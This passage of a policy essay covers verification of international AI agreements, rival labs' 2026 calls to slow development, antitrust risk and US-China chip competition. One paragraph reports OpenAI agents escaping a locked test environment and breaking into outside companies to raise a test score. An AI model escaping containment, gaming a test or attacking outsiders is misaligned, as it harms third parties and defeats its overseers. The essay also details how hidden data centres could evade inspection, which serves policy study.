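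Daley's proposed agreement is meant to warn each side of what the other is building, so that neither has to prepare for the worst. Daley concedes that a country would not want to give such warnings if it expected a short lead to become permanent. The National Institute for Public Policy objects more broadly that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over its industrial inputs. Daley's agreement avoids part of this objection because it would count an input and set no cap.

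### What inspectors would have to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four parts. Inspectors would have to establish that each declared run happened as described, that it followed the rules, that no known data centre carried out a large run in secret, and that nobody had a hidden data centre. A country that wanted to cheat could exploit whichever part was easiest to defeat, so strong checks on declared runs are worth little if hidden sites are easy to build.

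The agreement also needs a threshold for the size of training runs, which researchers measure in arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a much stricter treaty than Daley's. It would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, possibly for decades, and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Nobody could keep chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, outside a monitored site. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare this treaty with three other proposals, which would ban training above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations.

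### Known data centres

The simplest record is a list of chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Because there are so few suppliers, inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre.

Existing chips are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. A rival would also learn from a full inventory how much compute a country could mobilise in a crisis.

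A list of chips does not show what they are being used for. To check a training run that a developer has declared, inspectors could repeat randomly chosen segments of it and compare the results. If the developer had invented 5% of the segments, and repeating an invented segment always exposed it, repeating 60 segments would catch the developer about 95% of the time. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fake segments that pass, and researchers do not yet have reliable tests to prevent this.

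Repeating a declared run would not reveal a second run on the same chips. Power meters and other sensors might, because chips doing undeclared work use more electricity than the declared work needs. Operators could fit sensors to existing data centres, but the measurements are imprecise. With a 5% error, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could hide the work of 5,000, enough for a run of 10²⁴ operations in under five days. Greater precision might require a sensor for every chip, so manufacturers would have to make millions.

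Network taps would give inspectors a closer view by copying a sample of the data that passes between chips. Inspectors could then check whether the data fitted the declared run, but they could read the data only if the developer left it unencrypted or shared the key. The best taps would also require new hardware beside the chips.

Chips could also keep their own records. Some leading chips already offer confidential computing, which lets a program work on secret data and sign its result without showing the data to anyone. With more development, a chip could certify which code and data produced a model. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions are secure enough. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers usually cannot repair flaws in a chip's hardware after making it, and replacing four million H100s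 at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but that a few years of serious effort would probably make it possible. They think engineers could design and install external devices in as little as several months, whereas new chip features would take several years to spread. They hope confidential computing in existing chips could allow a quick start. Intel's record makes a quick start doubtful between hostile states, and Harack and colleagues call for more research on whether confidential computing can withstand very sophisticated attacks.

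Inspectors can already visit data centres. Under Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty, they would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. If they could not tell what a chip was doing, the operator could switch it off and they could check that it stayed off. This needs no new technology, but inspectors may see much that is unrelated to the agreement, and idle chips are expensive. Using a financial model, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late would cost more than $500 million over the centre's life.

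### Hidden data centres

A smaller site is easier to hide but takes longer to train a model. The training times in the table are based on an assumed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per H100, about half the chip's rated speed.

| H100s | Power | Cooling equipment | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Very large cooling plant | 6 hours | 23 days |
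| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 2 days | 8 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 8 months | 63 years |

Satellites can photograph data centres' cooling equipment without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a computer program examining satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. This is only one test, and intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records can help if power companies share them, but a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine may also draw 10 megawatts day and night.

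If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, a hidden site would need about 10,000 H100s to reach it within a year, so satellites would have a good chance of finding the site. The proposed treaty's limit is 10²⁴, which a hundred H100s in a 12-metre container could reach in about eight months. Scher and colleagues therefore also need their limit of 16 unmonitored chips, and to enforce it inspectors would have to find almost every chip that already exists.

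Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a country could in theory train a model with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s under water, but only in demanding conditions. Underwater microphones might detect the site. Maintenance would be much easier in a mine, and an ordinary industrial building would be simpler still, because deliveries and staff would attract little attention. A hidden site would not have to draw on the public grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce enough electricity for 100,000 H100s.

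### Whistleblowers and intelligence

The people who work in a building know what it does, even if it looks ordinary from outside. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its Gemini models. An agreement could protect and reward employees who reported violations, and let inspectors interview staff. Governments could also rely on spies and intercepted messages, as they do now.

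These methods need little new technology, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that human intelligence could be ready in less than a year, but nobody knows how well they would work. If each of 300 people had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, there would be a 78% chance that at least one of them did. If the government used only 30 people, chosen for loyalty and closely watched, the chance would be at most 14%. Harack and colleagues would not let an agreement depend on staff alone. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence as three of six largely separate ways to verify an agreement. The other three are sensors, network taps and security features in chips. Tampering with a sensor or a chip also takes people, any of whom might report it, so potential whistleblowers make the technical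 checks harder to defeat.

Insiders can also reveal too much. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting interviews to agreed questions and having whistleblowers report privately to the inspectors. A government might still fear that an employee willing to report a violation would also pass on a technical secret.

### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

Daley argues that the problems of verification make each other worse. A country that fears spying restricts the data it shares, so its rival is less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country can use this doubt to demand stronger proof. That requires more access, which makes the first country more afraid of spying.

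Better AI may not break this cycle. A system that can find a forbidden run in monitoring data may also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's data centres are. Governments would have to consider what future systems could extract from data that a rival had kept. AI can also help a country hide its activities. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) describes a similar contest over secret nuclear programmes, in which advances in both detection and concealment could leave governments less certain of what their rivals have.

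Harack and colleagues propose a design that would reveal much less. During a training run, the developer's hardware would produce cryptographic commitments, short codes that make any later change to the data detectable without revealing the data. The developer would later send the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that the two countries had built and guarded together. Computers there would check that the data matched the codes, test whether the run had followed the rules, and release only the result.

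If the result is a single yes or no, it contains one bit of information. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 16 trillion bits, so nobody could steal the model through such answers. The tests could also use AI auditors to look for unexpected problems, as a human inspector would, and then wipe the auditors' memories. If the neutral data centre were secure, the design would answer much of Daley's concern about the contents of a declared run.

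It would not hide how many runs a country declared or when it declared them, so a rival could still learn the pace of a laboratory's work, which is partly what the agreement is meant to reveal. If countries reported runs in batches or after a delay, they would hide more, but Daley points out that a report received after a model is finished comes too late to be a warning.

The design also cannot find a hidden data centre, because the neutral site can check only the data somebody sends it. To look for hidden sites, inspectors might have to enter military bases or secret laboratories, where the transparency-security trade-off is worst. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the civilian economy, so inspectors could look for it without seeing much else. But Daley's agreement also covers ordinary large training runs, and the same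 data centre may serve a company's customers, an intelligence agency and the armed forces.

Daley's cycle is therefore a more serious problem for finding hidden sites than for checking declared ones. He does not measure its strength, and better analysis could also reduce the data inspectors need. He proposes that the inspected country should be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, a property he calls filterability. Researchers have reduced unnecessary disclosure in six limited verification tasks, but Daley says it is still a conjecture that filterability would work against a hostile state.

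### Compute as a measure

A threshold that covers dangerous models today may not cover them in a few years. Scher and colleagues cite research which found that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in two years a run that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take about 10²⁵, and a secret project that needs 100,000 H100s now would need about 10,000. Chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as the year before. If both trends continued, the power such a project needed would fall from 130 megawatts to 10, the limit of reliable satellite detection, in about 20 months.

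Lowering the threshold every year would help only while inspectors could still find the smaller sites. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of progress at the usual rate. Developers can also make a model more capable after training by using more compute for each answer, which a rule about training runs would not cover.

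A country could also divide a training run among many small data centres. Harack and colleagues assume that this will become nearly as efficient as using one large site, so their plan covers small data centres too. Dividing a run would hide it from satellites more easily than from chip tracking or whistleblowers, because the project would still need the same number of chips and probably more staff.

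Scher and colleagues would slow these trends by restricting research that makes AI more capable or more efficient. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where they work, describes an early study which found that about two-thirds of the improvements it examined had required less computing power than 16 H100 chips provide. Limits on chips would not have prevented those improvements, so inspectors would also have to watch researchers, for example through auditors inside AI companies. They could also check that monitored training runs used only approved methods, which would make it harder to test a secret discovery on a large scale.

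The institute guesses that progress in AI methods would fall to about a third of its current speed if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on them. Watching 500 people is manageable, but AI systems already do part of the research at leading companies. As they do more, a secret project will need fewer people who might reveal it, and its most important researchers may be copies of a program. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents could be required to report violations, but a government could remove that behaviour before starting a secret project.

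### How long a secret project could last

The institute guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under the proposed treaty. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Its supporting research, *Additional research for Plan A*, at one point gave a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before allowing for the chance of detection. Under the table's assumptions, 10,000 H100s would take eight months to perform 10²⁶ operations, 500,000 would take five days, and 1.5 million would take less than two days.

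How soon anyone would notice cheating depends mainly on what intelligence agencies can do, which is secret. Suppose a country took a year to build a hidden site with 100,000 H100s and then trained a model there for 23 days. If its rival had a 10% chance of discovering the project each month, the project would have a 28% chance of staying hidden through construction and a 26% chance of staying hidden until training ended. If the monthly chance were 3%, the project would have a 68% chance of staying hidden until training ended. Even then, the 32% chance of detection would be just enough to deter cheating in Gan's example of a pause.

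In this example, the hidden site is most likely to be detected during construction. Training may be over before inspectors can arrange a visit, so early warning depends on noticing missing chips, unusual building work or people who have changed jobs. A country that built its hidden site before signing would avoid most of this risk. Scher and colleagues think large secret government sites probably do not exist yet but may appear if governments wait too long to reach an agreement.

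### What verification would cost

Nobody has published a full budget for verifying an AI agreement. At the H100's price of $30,000, the world's 20.2 million frontier chips would cost about $600 billion. If an external sensor cost $300, an invented figure, fitting one to every chip would cost about $6 billion. The two sides would recover this if knowing more about each other let them avoid buying chips equal to 1% of the current stock. Replacing four million insecure chips would cost $120 billion, so they would have to avoid buying chips equal to 20% of the stock. Building better security into chips that companies were going to buy anyway would be much cheaper.

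A slow inspection could cost more than the sensors it relies on. If the losses in the Carnegie Endowment's model rise evenly with time, opening a 100-megawatt data centre a month late costs about $42 million. Sensors for the roughly 77,000 H100s it could power would cost $23 million.

Daley's agreement would replace only some vigilance. Both countries could keep racing, and they would still need their intelligence agencies to look for hidden sites. They would save by preparing less for surprises. Scher and colleagues' treaty would end the race to train larger models, which could save far more. But they acknowledge that it would also mean giving up useful AI, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and ending the American lead.

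Developing the technology would be cheap in comparison. Baker and colleagues listed $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for devices that could monitor AI chips, and expected another $2 million to $10 million from a programme announced in 2025. Even with the full $10 million, the total is less than the price of 500 H100s.

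## Rival AI companies that say they want to slow down

AI companies can slow down without a treaty. In 2026 the heads of four of the largest American developers said the industry should slow down. What their companies did next is the closest thing so far to a test of whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma.

### From June to August

On June 4 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. By then, its AI was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Anthropic warned that AI might soon design its own successors without much human oversight, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Jack Clark, a company co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, wrote the proposal. On television, Clark likened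 his situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake, Quartz (2026) reported.

Anthropic wanted several well-funded developers to join a mechanism for verifying each other's restraint, and did not offer to stop alone. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, gives one reason why nobody would go first. Each company may believe that it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. Every company can believe this at once, although at most one can be right. The belief increases the exploitation loss, because a company that relaxes alone loses its place and, in its own view, leaves the technology to less careful developers.

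In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused. Lawfare attributes this to mistrust, since no company could be confident that the others would follow. Amodei thinks instead that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to act on their own or to deceive anyone, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. If he is right, the companies were not in a mutual vigilance equilibrium at the time, because they had little to gain from slowing down together. He now believes that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. A joint slowdown may therefore have become more attractive by 2026, even if the companies trusted each other no more than before.

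On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. One of the companies was Hugging Face, which hosts models and data that AI developers share. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. In August OpenAI also said it would slow the development of its newest model, Astra, because of concerns about cybersecurity (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

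OpenAI made neither decision conditional on what its rivals did. It had its own reason to slow down, since its agents had attacked outsiders and could do so again. For a company in that position, the danger from its own models can for a while outweigh the danger of falling behind. So although the halt is good evidence that a frontier developer can stop for a time, it does little to show that the developer trusts its competitors. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in early September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and thought that companies had not yet used the extra time for serious preventive controls.

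A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people soon signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Fortune (2026) reported that they asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

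The signatories wrote that no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". Axios calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma, but it sounds more like a trust dilemma, because the signatories wanted help in stopping together. Their employers may not share that wish, since a chief scientist who would accept a slower race works for investors who may not.

### What the chief executives promised

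In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* dates Amodei's essay to a few days later, September 12.

According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. That evening, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. None named a speed, a date or a model that his company would hold back.

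Amodei's plan had three parts, and Anthropic promised only one unconditionally. Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, including offices, access badges and company laptops. The evaluators would be able to check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman called the proposal a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports.

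The other two parts depended on other people. In one, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thought this agreement would need government support for legal reasons. In the second, democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said the democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

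The game explains why the companies divided their promises in this way. A developer that lets in evaluators when its rivals do not gives up some privacy but no speed, so its exploitation loss is small enough for it to go first. A developer that slows down alone could lose much more. Evaluators cannot slow a company by themselves, but once it has accepted a limit, they can confirm that it is keeping to it, which would raise its rivals' confidence towards their trust thresholds.

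A company needs that confidence about all its rivals at once. Suppose four companies each have a trust threshold of 80%, and a company that relaxes suffers the full exploitation loss if any of the others stays vigilant. A company that is 90% sure of each of its three rivals, and sees their decisions as independent, is only 73% sure of all three, so it keeps racing. It would have to be about 93% sure of each to relax. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, found that some technology leaders bristled at the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. If one large company held out for this reason, that could be enough to keep the others vigilant.

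### Sacks's dare

Late on the day the essay appeared, the investor David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour. He said it might instead be an "election-season psyop".

Sacks was right that the companies had given up nothing by making the endorsements, but sincere companies that did not yet trust their rivals would also fail his test. He had spent the day drawing attention to the argument that a slowdown would let foreign adversaries catch up. If that argument was right, a company that took up his dare would have harmed its country.

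Altman replied two days after the essay that OpenAI did not intend to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Both were answering the charge that the companies would do nothing without the government. A week after Altman's reply, OpenAI and Anthropic released their competing models and cut prices. Anthropic gave a more substantial answer on November 30, describing what it was doing to slow itself down.

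### The antitrust problem

By then the companies' statements had led to a lawsuit. On September 18 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). In *Buist v. Anthropic* they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want a jury trial, an order to stop the conduct, and three times the damages they can prove.

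The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It does not stop a company from slowing down by itself, or even from following a rival's example, so the plaintiffs have to show that the companies agreed to do so. They have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' responses as the acceptance.

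Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. The plaintiffs say that no waiver exists, and that the companies showed they knew the risk by asking for one. They treat Altman's decision not to wait as proof of intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and under American law they may not need to. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that bidding wars would lead to unsafe structures, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. In a closer case from 1969, the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution-control equipment. The carmakers settled without a trial.

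Existing law leaves room for much of what the companies say they want. Courts usually weigh the benefits of joint research and technical standards against the harm to competition. Since 1984, Congress has also limited the damages owed by research ventures to the actual loss, provided they notify the government. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could generally share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Competitors may also lobby together for new rules. Anthropic and OpenAI could probably warn each other about agents that escape from tests, agree on how to test for such escapes, and give the same evaluators access. An agreement not to train a better model before a given date would be much harder to defend, because it would limit what customers can buy.

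Altman's statement that OpenAI need not wait is therefore reasonable for safety work, but Amodei had good reason to worry about limits on pace. Such limits would also do the most to reduce the need for vigilance. A company could make a conditional commitment, a promise to restrain itself that binds only if named others do the same. This would limit its losses from rivals exploiting its restraint. But a conditional promise that rivals publicly accept closely resembles the agreement that the plaintiffs describe.

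The risk of a lawsuit makes relaxing less attractive even if the companies would win in court. Suppose that, in the version of the basic game where G is 1, relaxing by agreement brings each company an expected legal cost of 0.5. Each then gets 9.5 instead of 10 when both relax, and the trust threshold rises from 80% to 89%. If the expected cost is more than 1, relaxing together gives each company less than the 9 it would get by racing against a relaxed rival. The trust dilemma then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, which greater trust can't solve.

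A government could remove this obstacle by setting the limit itself, since companies would then be obeying a law rather than conspiring. In September, the Trump administration showed little interest in doing so. It dismissed the request for an exemption as "moat-digging", a term for keeping competitors out, and Trump said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers of AI.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. According to Amodei, it advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's work with embedded evaluators. It did not make them compulsory, and two months later Amodei was still asking for a law requiring such evaluators. A recommendation gives a company little more assurance about its rivals than their own promises did.

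### What has changed since September

Anthropic has gone furthest. Outside evaluators have begun work there, and on November 30 Amodei listed several more measures, which he called experiments, not permanent commitments (Parekh, 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*).

| Step | Did it depend on rivals? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | No | At work in Anthropic; OpenAI has promised the same |
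| Later start to pretraining the next model | No | Anthropic has moved it from November to January at the earliest |
| Wait before a new model helps to improve future ones | No | Anthropic is trying 14 days |
| Pause in the general release of new frontier models | No | Anthropic will wait until it has better safeguards against misuse |
| Common limits on the rate of progress | Yes, and on government | Amodei is asking Congress to legislate |

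Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to alignment, security and safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 others are following, including several of the company's most senior specialists in AI capabilities. These moves could slow the company's research more than a postponed start date does, because the people who would have used the extra weeks to improve the model are doing other work.

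OpenAI's conduct looks more like ordinary competition. In November it released two new models, described in its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed Amodei's call for guardrails on the day of his second essay. A company might call for rules that would apply to everyone because it is waiting for others to slow down, or because it hopes they will slow down first.

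The size of Anthropic's slowdown depends on how one measures it. If American developers are typically three months apart, a six-week delay gives up half of a typical lead. Lifland instead measures it by how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. In the AI Futures Project's model, the median effect is only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed one stage of training but continued its research.

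The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the same model because it applies each time a new system could speed up research. If Anthropic kept the wait in place while AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that, even under generous assumptions, this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These projections all have wide margins of error, and nobody has yet measured a slowdown at any frontier developer.

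Investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic went public on November 19, raising $81 billion, and that its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. Investors may have thought that six weeks was too short for a rival to exploit, that safer models would sell better, or that new laws would favour Anthropic. The one-day rise does not show which explanation is right, but it suggests that a company can slow down a little without its shareholders punishing it.

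*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) says the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. But companies judge each other partly by the models they release, so while Anthropic holds back its best models, OpenAI has to guess how good they are. A cautious guess would be high. The evaluators inside Anthropic know more, but they cannot share all of it.

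### What METR saw and rivals could not

Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, to review internal data and interview staff. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it could have helped other developers speed up.

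Companies face a trade-off between transparency and security, because evidence of how fast a laboratory is moving also tends to show how it does so. If Anthropic had published everything, OpenAI could have checked METR's conclusion and copied Anthropic's methods. Instead, OpenAI has learned that a rival is speeding up but cannot judge how solid the finding is. That may be the worst combination for mutual restraint, since it gives rivals a reason to hurry but little help in telling whether they need to.

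An evaluator with full access can partly solve the problem by publishing a verdict without the evidence, as the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would do. METR reached a verdict that a company would not choose for itself, and its access allowed it to find that Anthropic's own risk report in August had understated the acceleration. However, rivals have to trust the evaluator, and the company under review still decides how much the public can see.

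METR's estimate is also weak evidence about whether pacing works, because it covers the months before Anthropic's November measures. It does show how far a company could slow down and still move quickly. At twice its former rate, Anthropic could cut its speed by a third and still improve its models about a third faster than it did before October 2025. Amodei made the same point in general terms in September, when he wrote that progress would "still seem fast". A rival therefore could not infer from rapid progress that Anthropic had broken a promise to slow down without knowing how fast Anthropic could have gone.

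### Whether the calls serve the leaders

Many critics think the leading companies want a slowdown because it would protect them. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making a case to stop open-source AI and concentrate "enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that a company might simply be glad of a reason to spend less, since spending billions on a race to build the biggest model may not be the best way to win customers.

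Albergotti's suggestion does not mean the companies are insincere, since saving money is a normal reason for rivals to slow down together. But saving money this way can hurt customers and smaller developers that depend on openly released models. If the leading companies agreed to stop competing and kept their positions, they would be better off whether or not anyone else was safer. This is why competitors cannot satisfy antitrust law just by saying that an agreement between them is good for the public.

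Some details of Amodei's proposals count against the idea that he wants protection. His rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would not burden a start-up with small models. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that mainly wanted protection would more likely ask for the opposite. The companies also cut prices after their leaders endorsed pacing, whereas a successful cartel would have raised them.

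Other proposals would help Anthropic commercially. Its policy chief, Sarah Heck, responded to the September essay by calling for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China, which would hold back the makers of the best open models. A rule that blocks a new model until its developer shows it is safe could also be hardest on a company just reaching the frontier, with little experience of such tests. Neither effect proves that safety is a pretext, since both measures might also reduce the risk.

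Amodei says competition can improve safety through what he calls a "race to the top". When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators came within hours of Anthropic's, which fits this account. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has more influence on other companies when it is ahead, so it has a reason to race for the lead, and its rivals race to keep up. Amodei concedes that the method also works to some extent for a company that is not leading, which weakens the argument for staying in front.

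Anthropic's old allies have become critics too. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports mounting criticism from the AI safety community, and Lifland thinks the company should go much further. Like Sacks, they object to how little the companies had given up. A six-week delay followed by a rise in the share price does not settle the question of Anthropic's motives. Amodei has said that he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by January. If he did so while OpenAI kept releasing models, Anthropic would risk much more of its lead, and its motives would be harder to doubt.

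## The United States and China

Even if every American developer slowed down, Chinese developers could continue. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that the American executives who warned of catastrophe in September also felt strong pressure to keep building, largely because of Chinese competition. Each government reasons about the other in much the same way.

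### How each government explains itself

Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins", and played down the need to slow the technology. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who has led the AI talks with China, regards a Chinese lead as a grave danger. Amodei agreed with Bessent in his September essay, in a passage that *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes, and added that Chinese projects could come to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. On this view, the United States cannot pause because China would not. Washington has not tested that prediction by proposing a joint pause.

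Chinese officials talk more about development and cooperation. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two "leading AI powers" needed to work together to govern the technology, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the organization as a way to offer developing countries an alternative to a few dominant American companies.

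China has its own argument for vigilance. In its 2017 plan for AI, the government called the technology a new focus of international competition and aimed for world leadership by 2030. In April 2025, after several rounds of American chip controls, Xi called for self-reliance in AI. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, reports that Beijing dismissed Amodei's essay as fearmongering and a "Cold War playbook".

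The American and Chinese governments each justify their AI development in a way that gives the other a reason to continue. American officials say they must keep going because China will, and Chinese officials say they must become self-reliant because the United States withholds technology.

### Chips

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips was no longer enough and that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible". The next month the Commerce Department stopped companies from selling China the best AI chips, or the machines that make them, without a licence. Unlike most moves in a race, these controls slow the rival down. In the unequal contest described earlier, they make each unit of Chinese spending less effective.

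China responded partly with export controls of its own. In 2023 it began to restrict exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. In October 2025 it announced much wider controls on rare earths, then suspended them for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea.

Beijing also pushed its companies towards Chinese chips. In the summer of 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about possible back doors and discouraged companies from buying the chip. Beijing remained wary after Washington relaxed its restrictions a little, perhaps because it had learned from them that the supply could stop at any time.

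The controls also cost American companies money. Nvidia warned in April 2025 that a new licence requirement for the H20 would lead to charges of up to $5.5 billion. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Amodei opposes such sales. In January 2026 he wrote that China was "several years behind" in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that there was no reason to give its industry "a giant boost" during the critical period, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports.

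Xi still wants the controls loosened, and Roytburg lists this among Xi's top requests at the September summit. At the UN Security Council that week, Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, warned against using safety as a pretext for denying countries technology. The US and China had agreed in May to set up a Board of Trade, but it appears to cover only "non-sensitive goods". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* infers that advanced chips, AI and export controls are outside its scope. If so, China has to raise its main complaint elsewhere, most likely with Trump.

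### Copying by distillation

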